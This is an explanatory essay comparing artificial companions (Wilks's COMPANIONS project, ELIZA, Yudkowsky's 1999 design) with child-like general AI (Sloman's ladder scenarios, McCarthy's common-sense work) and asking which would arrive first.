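# Which comes first: talking companion systems or general artificial minds with child-like cognition

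## What is being compared, and what arriving first means

An artificial companion is a conversational computer system designed to get to know one person over a long relationship. A general artificial mind is a system that can handle many unrelated kinds of task, including ones its builders never planned for. A modest version would have the understanding of a young child. People who work on artificial intelligence, or argue about it, have disagreed for decades over which would arrive first. Much of the disagreement comes from how the question is worded.

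Two imaginary machines show the contrast. In *Making Information Personal*, Yorick Wilks (2018) pictured an old person on a sofa beside a soft toy or a "large furry handbag" that talks. Wilks was a computer scientist who had led COMPANIONS, a European research project on devices of this kind. The device sits there chatting for much of the day, reminds its owner about pills, helps to put a lifetime of photographs in order, and can help to work out during which of two marriages a father died. The second machine, in the same room, understands its surroundings as a four-year-old does. It knows that a cup pushed off the table will fall and that the biscuits are still in the cupboard after somebody shuts the door. It can work out that the person on the sofa cannot see the slippers behind the sofa, and fetch them, though it might be poor company.

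### Narrow, general and human-level

A narrow system, such as a program that takes ticket orders by telephone, serves one kind of use and cannot transfer its ability to others. A general system handles many unrelated kinds of task, including some that nobody built it for. A human-level system can do what a typical adult can do across the range of mental tasks. A mind can be general but well below that level, as a four-year-old's is.

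Usage in the field is less consistent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reserves "narrow" for systems that perform a single function at human level or better, and adds that most experts still put Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT in this category, though some think current models have moved beyond it. ChatGPT fits poorly in that category. It runs on a language model, a neural network that learns to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text and is then trained further to answer and to act. The same model can draft a letter of complaint and find the fault in a computer program. Calling that one narrow function means treating everything short of a complete adult intellect as narrow, which leaves no category for a child-like mind. In the plain sense of the words, today's large language models are general systems with uneven abilities.

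A scale of generality is more useful here than a single dividing line. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a framework by Morris and colleagues that separates how well a system performs a task from how many kinds of task it can perform. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this framework still sorts systems into two categories, and proposed five degrees of generality, the highest of which covers all human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes both schemes.

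Even so, a scale of mastered tasks would put a four-year-old near the bottom, below many programs that nobody would call childlike, although the child has the capacity to learn the next task. François Chollet's objection to benchmarks, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also records, is that a high score measures skill, and enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Two terms describe what such a score misses. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Continual learning is acquiring lasting new knowledge and skill during use, without a separate round of training. Small children are good at both, and a system could know far more than they do while being bad at both.

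### Wilks's five features

Many things have gone by the name of companion. Peltu and Wilks (2008), in *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, summarised an Oxford forum whose participants stretched the term to mobile phones, car navigation systems and a robot vacuum cleaner. If those count, companions arrived long ago and there is nothing to argue about. Wilks's own definition is stricter. A Companion, which he wrote with a capital letter, has five distinguishing features:

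1. It has no central or overriding task, and its conversation never reaches a point where it is complete, although it may carry out tasks along the way.
2. It can sustain a conversation over a long period, ideally the whole life of its principal user.
3. It belongs to that one user, knows a great deal about him or her, and serves that person's interests.
4. It forms some kind of relationship with the user, with aspects that people associate with emotion.
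5. It has access to the internet, both for information and in order to get things done.

An earlier version, in Wilks (2010), *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?*, had slightly stronger requirements. Wilks made shared initiative essential to the relationship, so the Companion raises subjects as well as responding to them. He also gave examples of what getting things done might involve, such as booking a restaurant table or calling a doctor. None of this requires embodiment, meaning a body (real or simulated) through which a system perceives and acts.

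The definition excludes two older kinds of program, task agents and chatbots. Task agents, such as the speech systems for travel booking that date back to work at MIT in the early 1990s, stop once the booking is made. Chatbots can continue a conversation indefinitely, but they do not build up knowledge of the user. The early ones were ELIZA, a 1960s program that built its replies largely from keywords in what the user typed, and PARRY, a 1971 program with numerical values for fear and anger that changed during a conversation and determined the next reply. In 2018 Wilks still classed Siri and Alexa as chatbots, because they had no real knowledge of their owners and started afresh with each input.

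So a Companion differs from a task agent in having no point at which its work is finished, and from a chatbot in remembering a particular person. The five features don't specify how much a Companion has to understand. Wilks raised this question himself and said it had no clear answer. Much of the disagreement over which comes first is about how to answer it.

### The Turing test

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), brought both conversation and childhood into the subject. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, to find out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, a judge converses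 in text and must tell the machine from the human. Turing also expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He meant those figures as a forecast, though they are easily mistaken for a pass mark.

Turing's test is a poor measure of either a talking companion or a child-like mind. A five-minute conversation with a stranger cannot show whether a companion remembers what its user said months ago. The interrogator also cannot demand practical demonstrations, which are most of what a small child has to offer. Imitating a human can also conflict with being useful. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Such a mistake may help a machine pass for human,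 but it would be a fault in a device that pays its owner's bills. Wilks said explicitly that his Companions would not pretend to be human.

### A child of two to five

Turing suggested, towards the end of the same paper, that simulating a child's mind and educating it might be easier than programming an adult's. He thought of the child's brain as something like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The child in later robotics proposals is much more developed. In *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, a set of notes from the early 2000s, Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, aimed for a machine with many of the abilities of a two-to-five-year-old. He called the age range "illustrative rather than definitive", but deliberately passed over both the newborn and the adult. His test cases include a child that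 refuses to climb a ladder with loose rungs and can explain why.

*The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, Sloman's 2004 manifesto for a British research programme, describes a robot that finds its way around a typical home, fills a kettle and boils the water, and carries a tray of tea up and down stairs. It can discuss a simple story about things that happen in its world. It knows what another person can or cannot see, and uses that to decide what help to give. It should also know what it is doing and why, and be able to discuss the alternatives.

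Every item on the list involves common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that people use without stating it. One example, which Wilks borrowed from John McCarthy, a founder of AI, is that fingers go into water when pushed but not into tables. A child-like mind is a general system with the understanding, learning and practical competence of a child aged roughly two to six. Neither fluent speech nor a vast store of facts is enough on its own.

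Adult ability is a much higher bar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "human-level", which refers to a typical adult. Some writers reject the idea of such a bar. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way.

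The point about variation is fair, and it applies to four-year-olds too. Naming the tasks, as Sloman did with his kettles and ladders, solves this problem. Whether the human mind is general matters less here, because we can ask which of two lists of abilities machines acquire first without deciding whether either list is universal.

### What counts as arriving

A machine can be said to arrive when a laboratory builds one, when shops sell it, or when it does its job well. These dates may be decades apart. By 2010, the COMPANIONS project had a demonstration version of a Senior Companion, a conversational program for old people. Millions of people had Tamagotchis well before that, but these 1990s toy pets, which owners fed by pressing buttons, could not speak. The furry handbag that knows its owner for life would be an arrival in the third sense.

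Wilks moved between these senses within a single lecture. He told his audience that Companions were coming, and that in a small way they had already arrived some decades earlier. He described Siri and Alexa as the first commercial attempts at talking Companions, but said they were not Companions because they lacked memory. These statements don't really contradict each other, but they would let either side of an argument about which comes first cite him in support.

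The two literatures also imply different standards for arriving. Sloman presented the child-like robot as a scientific project whose success would be a working demonstration, with useful applications as a bonus. Companions are for owners, so people naturally count them as having arrived when someone can buy one. The first companion on sale and the first child-like robot in a laboratory are therefore different kinds of events. Sales are also weak evidence of a companion's quality, because people can become attached to very simple devices. Sensible adults felt guilty about neglecting a Tamagotchi.

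The most demanding standard for how good a companion must be comes from Sloman's 2010 book chapter, *Requirements for Artificial Companions*. He considered a companion "without arbitrary restrictions", whose user may need advice about what to do with their hands, which device to get or how to use it. He argued that such a companion would sometimes need the vision, reasoning and planning abilities of a helpful domestic robot, even if it had no body. The table lists this standard with two easier ones for companions, and three standards for general minds.

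| Kind of system | Threshold | What the system has to do | Nearest written standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Keeps people company | Hold a person's interest and affection in conversation, whatever lies behind the replies | ELIZA and its descendants |
| Companion | Meets the five features | Converse over years with one user, whom it remembers and serves | Wilks |
| Companion | Gives sound advice on anything a user may need | Advise reliably on practical and physical matters as well as talk | Sloman |
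| General mind | A child of two to five | Understand, learn and act in an ordinary home, and explain what it is doing | Sloman |
| General mind | A six-year-old's understanding of people | Follow what others see, want, hope and fear, and adjust its help and answers | The social skills in Sloman's manifesto |
| General mind | An adult | Do what a typical adult can do across the range of mental tasks | *A Definition of AGI*, which is stricter |

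The row for a six-year-old covers the part of a child's mind that matters most to a companion. The age is approximate, because the social skills in the manifesto come from a project that considered modelling a child of perhaps three to five.

A March 1999 exchange on an internet mailing list about robot companions, including sexual ones, shows how much depends on the choice of row. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Artificial Companions*, proposed building the personality by combining ELIZA with an early speech-understanding system, a database of common-sense facts and a very large archive of written conversation. The program would match what it heard to stored text and return a suitable line. He said this would require no actual intelligence. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: Artificial Companions*, allowed that this might work for a really primitive companion, but he did not believe that anyone would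 be satisfied with it. He argued that a good companion would have to turn "clean the place up a bit" into a series of physical actions, which would require a model of the state of the world and at least a crude model of what the people around it were thinking and feeling.

Yudkowsky and Brown agreed that emotions were not the hard part, and Brown did not deny that Yudkowsky's simple design could be built, but they had different thresholds for what counts as a companion. If a companion only has to keep people company, Yudkowsky's design needs none of the abilities of a child of two to five, so it can come long before a child-like mind. If it has to satisfy Brown, it must include much of a small child's competence, so it cannot come first. The same holds for a companion with no body if it has to meet Sloman's threshold of giving sound advice, provided he is right about what such advice requires.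 The order may also change if the comparison is with an adult mind, since even a companion held to a fairly demanding standard has a good chance of arriving before one.

People have given four main answers to the question of which comes first. One is that companions do, because keeping a person company takes far less understanding than a child has. The opposite answer is that a companion worth relying on needs a child's general grasp of the world, so it must wait until machines have that. A newer view is that general language models came first and companions are products built on them, each with a persona (a character, name and manner that developers instruct or train the model to keep up). Others say there is no single order, because machines don't gain abilities in the sequence children do and may manage an adult's work in one field while failing at something a toddler finds easy.

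## The case that talking companions come first

The case that talking companions will come first rests on two claims. The first is that people will happily keep company with a machine that understands almost nothing, so a companion need not understand much. The second is that the parts of such a machine already exist and only need to be put together, whereas nobody knows what parts would make up the mind of a four-year-old. One claim could be true without the other. For example, users might be easy to please, but the existing parts might still not be good enough to please them.

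### How ELIZA produced a reply

Both claims owe a lot to ELIZA, the program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, laid out exactly how it worked, in the hope of breaking its spell. It reads its rules from a script, and the famous script imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, the kind who mostly hands patients' remarks back to them. In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user types "My mother takes care of me" and ELIZA asks, "Who else in your family takes care of you". With the published script one can retrace the steps:

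1. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary. As it goes, it swaps first and second person, so "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". The text is now "your mother takes care of you".
2. It picks the keyword with the highest rank. Here that is "my", with a rank of 2. If the user had mentioned a computer, that word would have won with a rank of 50.
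3. It tries the decomposition rules for "my". A decomposition rule is a pattern for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. The first one looks for "your", followed at any distance by a word from a list of family members, and it fits. "Mother" becomes part four and "takes care of you" becomes part five.
4. It applies a reassembly rule, which is a template for the reply. This pattern has four templates, and the program uses them in turn. The first, "Tell me more about your family", went out a moment earlier, when the user last mentioned her mother. The second is "Who else in your family" followed by part five, and that gives the reply.

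The program never needs a concept of a mother. The script lists eight family words, which do not include "aunt".

The most impressive reply in the conversation is the last. The user has said that her father is afraid of everybody, and then types "Bullies", which is not in the dictionary. ELIZA's reply is a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program built this reply, which looks like a therapist's insight, from one of her earlier sentences. Whenever "my" is the top keyword in a sentence, the program also stores a reworded copy, and it can output the oldest copy when a later input contains no keyword.

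The printed conversation seems to be genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers found early ELIZA code in Weizenbaum's archives, got it running again, and gave it the 1966 script with some misprints corrected. Its replies followed the printed ones in all but two places.

Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users supplied most of the understanding in its conversations. A psychiatrist is one of the few people who can act as if they know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist asks to hear about boats, the patient imagines a reason for the question and credits the psychiatrist with the knowledge and insight that reason would imply. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he gave no numbers. A page at Seton Hill University quotes a story from Richard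 Wallace, a later chatbot author, in which Weizenbaum's secretary is outraged to learn that he can read everyone's conversation logs. The story is second-hand, but it fits what Weizenbaum wrote.

Weizenbaum did not see any of this as a reason to build companions. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant ELIZA as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and its reputation as a chatbot was largely an accident. In the 1966 paper he argued that the crucial test of understanding is the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one hears. ELIZA stored almost nothing of what users typed, and it was designed to hide its failures to understand. Weizenbaum wanted a successor that would reveal those failures and slowly build a model of the person talking to it. If a man said that he was not married and later mentioned his wife, the program should be able to guess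 that he was widowed or divorced.

### Yudkowsky's design of 1999

Yudkowsky proposed keeping ELIZA's trick and enlarging its stock of replies. Others in the 1999 mailing-list discussion expected the job to be much harder. On 11 March, Terry Donaghe asked whether a convincing robot partner would need nearly human AI, and Brown agreed that it would. Brown later predicted that people would grow fond of such machines, as they do of pets. Brown also expected any reasonably functional one to be at least as smart as a cat, though Yudkowsky replied that a spider was the better comparison.

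Yudkowsky sketched a design that uses HEARSAY II, a speech system from the 1970s. A parser and Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, turn the user's remark into a rough model of what it is about. ELIZA-style rules then look for keywords in this model rather than in the remark itself. To reply, the machine searches a gigabyte of conversation from the best-written erotic stories on the internet for the remark most analogous to the user's. Yudkowsky conceded that the machine could not discuss Epictetus, but he expected most of what people said to it to be unoriginal, and the archive to have more touching answers than the remarks deserved. The machine could ignore anything ambiguous. He expected users to be tolerant, because ELIZA's users had taken it for human when it was only a terminal.

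The design represents emotions as "modes", which are states of the whole machine that certain events switch on and that then change its behaviour. An insult might switch on a sulky mode. The conversational part and the part that controls physical reflexes would communicate only through these modes, so neither would need to interpret what the other was doing. Yudkowsky also considered a "lizard level", in which the machine would blend the effects of several moods at once, but he thought the simpler "spider level", with one mode at a time, would be enough.

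No component was capable of original thought, so he said the design needed no actual intelligence. He also said that emotional machines would exist long before anyone could duplicate the simplest rational thought, and that people could build them immediately if anybody wanted them. He argued that emotions must be easy because dogs, rats and lizards have them.

The weak point is the search for an analogy, which requires most of the understanding that the design is supposed to do without. Suppose the user says, "I finally sold my mother's house." Whether the best match is a stored line about grief or one about money depends on what selling a parent's house usually means to people. Yudkowsky wrote as if a parser and Cyc would handle this step, and suggested that the machine would be no more sophisticated than the Structure Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies. But that program worked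 on descriptions that researchers had prepared for it, which is much easier than working on speech. The proposal was a sketch, with no program or trial behind it.

A few months later Yudkowsky suggested a bigger archive, the internet. He wrote that it was probably large enough for purely syntactic question-answering to have interesting effects. This kind of question-answering matches the form of words without regard to their meaning. The European researchers who built a companion in the following decade also relied on the web to supply information their program lacked.

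### The Senior Companion

The European Commission funded the COMPANIONS project from 2006 to 2009. It involved fifteen sites and 13 million euros, according to the speaker's biography for Wilks's talk *Artificial Companions as dialogue agents*. The project's first two prototypes were a Health and Fitness Companion, meant to record what its user ate and how much they exercised, and the Senior Companion, which talked with old people about their photographs. In *Demonstration of a prototype for a Conversational Companion for reminiscing about images*, Wilks, Catizone and colleagues (2010) explain that they built the Senior Companion early because experimental AI projects often spend all their time on design and have a prototype only at the very end, when nobody can learn from it.

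A conversation starts with a picture. Face-detection software finds the faces, so the program can ask about the person on the left without having identified them. The user answers aloud, and a speech recogniser transcribes the answer. Wilks put the accuracy of a recogniser trained on one person's voice in the high nineties per cent. Even so, speech recognition added far more uncertainty than spelling mistakes do in typed text, and a mobile phone of the time could not store enough of the software to handle a large vocabulary.

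The next module searches the sentence for names, places, dates and family relationships, and does not interpret the rest. It uses lists of about 40,000 first names and almost 800 relationships. If the user says "Mary is my sister", a rule matches a name, the words "is my" and a relationship. The program has already stored the user's name, John, so it extracts the fact that Mary is John's sister.

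A dialogue manager then selects what to keep and what to say. For example, it discards the fact that "Mary" is a noun, because no user wants to talk about that. It tracks the conversation with a stack of small prepared routines, each with its own tests and actions, so that either the user or the program can lead.

The facts it keeps are stored permanently, each as a subject, a relation and an object, so they are still there in the next session. About fifty inference rules derive new facts from old ones. For example, if Mary is John's sister, Tom is Mary's son and John is male, then John is Tom's uncle. This is close to what Weizenbaum had wanted for the man who mentions his wife, though it works only for family relationships.

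For other subjects, the program searches the web. If the photograph was taken in Paris, it queries travel sites, finds that the Eiffel Tower is a sight there, and asks whether the user saw it. If it can't classify a term the user mentions, it sends the term to an ordinary search engine and looks for usable patterns in the top results. Finally, a language module picks a sentence template at random from a set and fills in any gap, and an animated face speaks the sentence. In this respect, the Senior Companion works much like ELIZA. The Senior Companion can also read out the news and tell jokes, which it downloads from websites.

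In a sample conversation about a group photograph from a holiday in Zanzibar, the user identifies someone called Octavia as a daughter. The program had learned in an earlier conversation that the user had a daughter named Zoe, so it makes a real inference and remarks that Zoe is Octavia's sister. When the user says that the picture comes from Tanzania, the program asks whether the user has ever been to Zanzibar. The user says yes, and the program replies, "Great place, I hope you saw the beaches." This second exchange is closer to what Wilks called "a plausible illusion of general knowledge".

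The overall aim was to turn such conversations into a coherent story of the user's life. Wilks and colleagues said they had not achieved it. They called the combination of stored facts and rules weak, though powerful enough to mimic human reasoning about families.

### What people will put up with

Wilks's evidence about users came largely from toys. Besides the Tamagotchi, he pointed to Paro, a furry Japanese robot seal that has no language. He attributed its appeal to the many small motors under its skin, which push back when someone holds it. Peltu and Wilks describe an elderly Japanese widow who had a talking doll called Primo Puel. She kissed it, and felt safe with it in the house even when it was chattering to itself in the next room. She said it relieved her loneliness much better than praying in front of her dead husband's shrine. In experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in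 the 1990s, people avoided criticising their own computers' performance.

This is good evidence that people can become attached to a machine that understands nothing. It is much weaker evidence that they will tolerate shallow conversation, because a Tamagotchi and a robot seal never say anything. They can't make mistakes like congratulating someone on a death in the family, which Wilks lists among the classic blunders of chatbots. Primo Puel did talk, but the widow seems to have valued its presence more than its remarks, and she is only one person. Wilks also cited findings that suggest people are less tolerant of machines that talk. Customers disliked elaborate politeness from cash machines because they knew it was insincere, and many people found conversational programs cocky.

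ELIZA's success doesn't transfer easily to a companion. A therapist can ask about boats for an hour without giving offence, but a companion that has lived with someone for years and can still only ask to hear more about boats will eventually seem stupid or rude. Wilks more or less accepted this. He observed that dogs make excellent companions and know nothing, but that it is hard to keep up a long relationship with a conversational partner who knows little and doesn't remember what either side has said. His version of the case therefore needs a companion with substantial knowledge and memory, even if it doesn't need a child-like mind.

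The project did test people's willingness to talk. *Wizard of Oz Experiments for Companions* (Bradley, Mival and Benyon, 2009) reports experiments using a standard method in which a hidden person, the "wizard", plays the part of a machine that does not exist yet. Users talked about their photographs to an animated face, while the wizard listened and typed replies for a synthetic voice to read out. Over twelve formal sessions and many informal ones, the researchers found it quite easy to get users chatting and keep them engaged, and humour helped. They also tried the method with twelve schoolchildren aged ten and eleven, who enjoyed questioning an animated Winston Churchill about the Second World War for half an hour.

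These results support the claim that people will readily talk to a face on a screen. They provide little evidence about how people respond to shallow replies, because a human with ordinary common sense composed every answer. Several of the people who played the wizard found it hard to keep a conversation engaging, even though they had the understanding that the machine lacked.

Wilks also argued that people would buy talking companions. Old people are the fastest-growing part of the population in Europe and the United States, he said, and they have a fair amount of money to spend on technology. More and more of them live alone. Many cannot manage small buttons but still have to pay bills and remember to take their medicine. A device they could talk to would suit them well.

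Others at the 2007 Oxford forum on companions were less sure that designers knew what old people wanted. Newell warned that old people often have several minor disabilities at once and little confidence with new devices, and that their attitudes to technology differ from those of the people who design it. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to machines, described a disabled colleague whom nurses had abused in a care home. He told her that he would still prefer a human nurse, even one of his abusers, to a robot, because he could connect with that person's human story. Neither point shows that old people would refuse companions, and the widow with the doll suggests that some would be delighted. In any case, a large market gives companies a reason to build a companion but doesn't make one easier to build.

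### Whether the parts were good enough

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the same forum, stated the engineering claim most clearly. He held that the technology for artificial companions was already largely available and that they would become ordinary commodities sooner or later. He thought the remaining difficulties were formidable but well understood and surmountable.

That claim is only about companions, so something more general could still arrive sooner. To conclude that companions will come first, one has to add that a child-like mind is much further off. Yudkowsky said this openly in his remark about the simplest rational thought. Wilks had a narrower reason for expecting companions soon. In 2018 he said that most of the basic technologies, such as speech recognition, simple reasoning and memory, were already in place. He also removed a large part of the problem by leaving out the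 body. A companion in the form of a furry handbag has to talk and use the internet, but it doesn't have to walk, see or pick anything up. The Senior Companion supports his view for conversation about photographs, but Sloman said that even a companion without a body would sometimes need to understand the physical world.

The project's own researchers were less positive about its components. In a 2009 paper, published during the project's last year, Bradley and colleagues assessed speech recognition, language understanding, dialogue management, language generation and speech output, and judged only speech output to be mature. In their experiments the machine produced the speech and a hidden human did the rest, yet many users still had trouble understanding the synthetic voices. The researchers had wanted the same people to try the real prototypes as well, but these performed too poorly. The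 prototypes had a narrow vocabulary and were bad at recognising speech, understanding it and choosing a suitable reply.

Engineers did assemble the parts within two years. The resulting system remembered its user from one session to the next and drew correct conclusions about families, neither of which ELIZA could do. But somebody had to code each ability by hand. The team needed about twenty new extraction rules and fifty inference rules for photographs and relatives. Gardening, illness or a quarrel with a neighbour would each have needed more, and the web search was a stopgap for topics the rules didn't cover. If a companion's conversation can turn to any topic, there is no obvious end to the rules that people would have to write.

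It is also hard to say how close the prototype came to being good company, because there was no agreed way to measure that. Wilks and colleagues explained that one can judge a ticket-booking program by whether it gets the ticket, but a chat about old photographs has no such result. How long people use a program is little help, since a user may leave a ticket program quickly because it worked. The project therefore planned to have human judges rate how appropriate each of the Companion's remarks was. Those ratings measure whether a reply fits the conversation, but a program that scored well for an afternoon could still be tiresome after a month.

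In 2018 Wilks still expected sophisticated companions before long, although Siri and Alexa lacked the memory that the Senior Companion had eight years earlier. Memory had turned out to be one of the easier parts to build. It was harder to make a companion reply sensibly on subjects for which nobody had written rules. Companions gained that ability from language models in the 2020s.

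## The case that a child-like general mind comes first

Sloman expected the child-like mind to come first. In his 2010 chapter on artificial companions, subtitled "It's harder than you think", he argued that a helpful companion must understand the ordinary physical world around its user. Small children understand a good deal of that world, but nobody knew how to build a machine that did. If he was right, a dependable companion cannot come before a machine with much of a small child's mind.

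### Sloman's argument

Sloman reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Some of the people who would benefit from a companion will need advice about physical actions and devices.
2. To give sound advice of this kind, an adviser has to see the situation, have concepts for the objects and materials in it, reason about what they will do, plan a series of actions and solve problems along the way. A helpful domestic robot needs the same abilities.
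3. Removing the robot's arms and legs doesn't remove the need. A companion that has only a camera, a microphone, a keyboard and a screen still has to work out what its user should do.
4. So anyone who builds such a companion must solve many of the problems of building the robot, and in 2010 those problems were beyond the state of the art.

In her 2011 review of the book containing the chapter, Judith Masthoff mentions two of his examples. In one, the companion advises its user to scrape up spilled porridge with a spoon. In the other, it has to understand what somebody means by "the mug I used yesterday".

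The right way to clean up spilled porridge depends on its thickness and on the surface beneath it. A spoon works because porridge is thick enough to lift, but it would be useless for spilled tea. A wet cloth will finish the job on tiles, but rubbing a carpet with one pushes the porridge further in. A companion with a stored answer about porridge could handle that spill, but not a dropped jar of honey with broken glass in it. The phrase about the mug identifies an object by its history, so the companion must have noticed the mug yesterday and must recognise it today, perhaps upside down on the draining board.

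Sloman said a companion "without arbitrary restrictions" would need the robot's abilities "in some circumstances". According to Masthoff, he also separated companions that entertain from companions that help, and focused on helping because he thought it was harder. His argument therefore doesn't cover a machine that only tells jokes and listens to stories.

The argument requires the robot's understanding to come before the companion, or at least at the same time. It doesn't require a working robot first, because the companion can do without hands that don't drop things. Peltu and Wilks quote Sloman's view from 2007 that giving machines a grasp of the shapes, processes and causes in an ordinary house was "currently far beyond the state of the art". He added that the difficulties were perhaps not impossible to overcome if people analysed the problems properly.

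*Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics* (Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) gives a reason why even a machine without hands should need to know so much about handling things. Some animals are "deeply embodied", meaning that all their knowledge concerns how signals from their senses go together with signals to their muscles. Humans also know about the things themselves, such as surfaces and materials, in a form that doesn't depend on how anyone senses or moves them. For example, you can imagine what would happen to a wall made of packs of butter without ever having built one. Even the Portia spider may have a little of this knowledge. It prefers to pounce from above, and after looking around it sometimes takes a roundabout route on which it loses sight of its prey.

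Sloman did not think a mind needs a body. A companion needs to know about mugs and floors, and that knowledge is much the same whether or not the companion can pick up a mug. His argument therefore applies to Wilks's furry handbag, which has no limbs. But this also leaves a gap in the argument, because if the knowledge doesn't depend on having a body, a machine might be able to acquire it without one, and a companion could then have it even if nobody had ever built a robot child.

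### Why a child of two to five

In his notes on the robot project, Sloman gave scientific reasons for modelling a young child, and he did not claim that anyone could build a convincing replica within the next few decades. He preferred a child to an adult partly because an adult is already the product of one culture and one education. A child of four or five can still grow up in almost any culture, so whatever its mind consists of must be very general. He also thought that a machine with a child's abilities might be a necessary step towards one with an adult's.

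Sloman proposed finding out what a five-year-old's mind is like and then reasoning backwards to the newborn's, which must be capable of turning into it. Starting with the newborn might seem more natural, since it has learned less and there would be less to build. But Sloman objected that people who start there usually assume a newborn consists of some very general learning mechanisms and a few needs and drives, when evolution may have supplied something much more specific.

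John McCarthy argued along the same lines in *The Well-Designed Child*, a paper from the late 1990s that Sloman quotes. Objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them, and they usually move between two places by passing through the places in between. McCarthy thought that children, and dogs too, are very likely born equipped to see the world this way. A designer should therefore ask what a well-designed child would have built in. This differs from Turing's picture of the child's mind as a notebook full of blank sheets.

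McCarthy had also tried to explain why common sense is so hard for machines. In most AI problems, a fixed body of information determines the right answers. In everyday life, there is no limit on which facts may matter, and an inventive person can keep finding correct answers to a question indefinitely. For example, one way to measure the height of a building is to jump off it with a stopwatch. McCarthy listed seven problems that stood between AI and human-level intelligence, and expected many readers to find the list dismayingly long.

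Sloman and colleagues thought McCarthy's list of problems was far too short. The problems were mostly about thinking, answering questions and giving reasons, and children do a great deal before they can do any of those. They play with water, sand, mud, hair and food, and learn how different materials behave and which actions have which effects. Sloman and colleagues suspected that language depends on this older kind of understanding, contrary to the common view that symbolic intelligence depends on language.

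The evidence for this view came largely from animals. Betty, a New Caledonian crow at Oxford, made hooks out of wire, and lemurs have solved a problem that involves pulling food in with a cane, although they don't use tools in the wild. These cases are good evidence that an animal can understand objects without language. But the view that companions come first requires the reverse to be possible for a machine, which would have language without understanding objects. Biology couldn't settle whether that is possible, because no animal has ever been in that position.

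### The ladder

Sloman wanted to specify the child-like robot through scenarios, short scripts for episodes in which it shows what it can do. In his worked example, a child or robot wants a box from a high shelf. He left readers to work out which abilities each version needs, and the right-hand column of the table is one attempt at this.

| Situation | What the child does | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
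| The ladder is in place | Climbs up, takes the box and climbs down | Seeing, planning and moving towards a goal |
| The box is too far to one side | Climbs down, moves the ladder and tries again | Noticing that a plan has failed, and repairing it |
| The ladder is lying across the room | Drags it over and leans it against the wall | Seeing an object as useful before it is in position |
| Somebody asks why the child is climbing | Answers that it is to get the box | Knowing its own reasons, and which one the questioner wants |
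| Somebody asks about putting the foot of the ladder elsewhere | Says whether the ladder would be safe and would still reach | Reasoning about things that have not happened |
| Another child's ladder is too short at a safe angle | Suggests moving the foot closer, and offers to hold it | Planning for someone else, and dealing with the new danger |
| There are only rails, rungs and a mallet | Builds a ladder | Making a tool, including how to hold a part while hitting it |
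| The rungs are loose | Refuses to climb, explains why and suggests nails or glue | Judging a risk and inventing a remedy |
| Another child is about to climb the loose ladder | Gives a warning | Understanding that others can get hurt and don't like it |
| The child has done all this many times | Does it faster and more smoothly | Learning through practice |

Answering questions about the climb is harder than climbing. A child who said it was climbing the ladder "to increase my height above the floor" would be telling the truth, but the answer would sound strange. If there is another ladder closer to the box, "Why are you moving that ladder?" probably means "Why not use this one?", and a good answer might be that somebody has just painted the closer one. Sloman thought that explaining exactly why a ladder becomes unsafe as its foot moves away from the wall was too much to ask of a child, and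 perhaps of many adults, though the child might have a more intuitive answer.

The warning scenario matters most for companions. The child who gives the warning sees a loose rung and another child's foot, realises what is about to happen, knows that it would hurt, and speaks, without climbing, carrying or building anything. A companion on a sofa with a camera is in the same position, and so is one that has heard its user mention a ladder. If Sloman's domestic robot must understand this, then its mind and a small child's mind are largely the same. The argument in the chapter on companions depends on this point, but the chapter doesn't spell it out.

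He also required the machine to handle a large set of scenarios "without each one being explicitly programmed or designed or trained into the robot". A program with rules for ladders would fail if given a stool. Even the ladder example is simplified, since everything in it except the child is rigid. A full project might need thousands of scenarios, including ones about mud, glue, moods and quarrels over where to have a picnic. When Sloman last updated the notes, in 2007, he believed that no existing robot could explain and discuss its own actions.

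The idea came out of a meeting in 2002, when the director of DARPA, the American military research agency, asked for ways to measure progress. Sloman suggested putting about 200 scenarios into a rough order of difficulty and awarding points for them. But he warned that any single score would be misleading, because a child's abilities can't all be measured on one scale.

### Whether language alone is enough to require it

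Sloman's examples involve physical help. Other researchers made the broader claim that understanding language alone is as hard as general intelligence. In the 1980s they began to call such problems "AI-complete". They modeled the name on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation for problems so closely related that a fast method for solving any one would give fast methods for all the rest. By analogy, a program that really understood language would contain everything needed for planning, reasoning and the other parts of intelligence.

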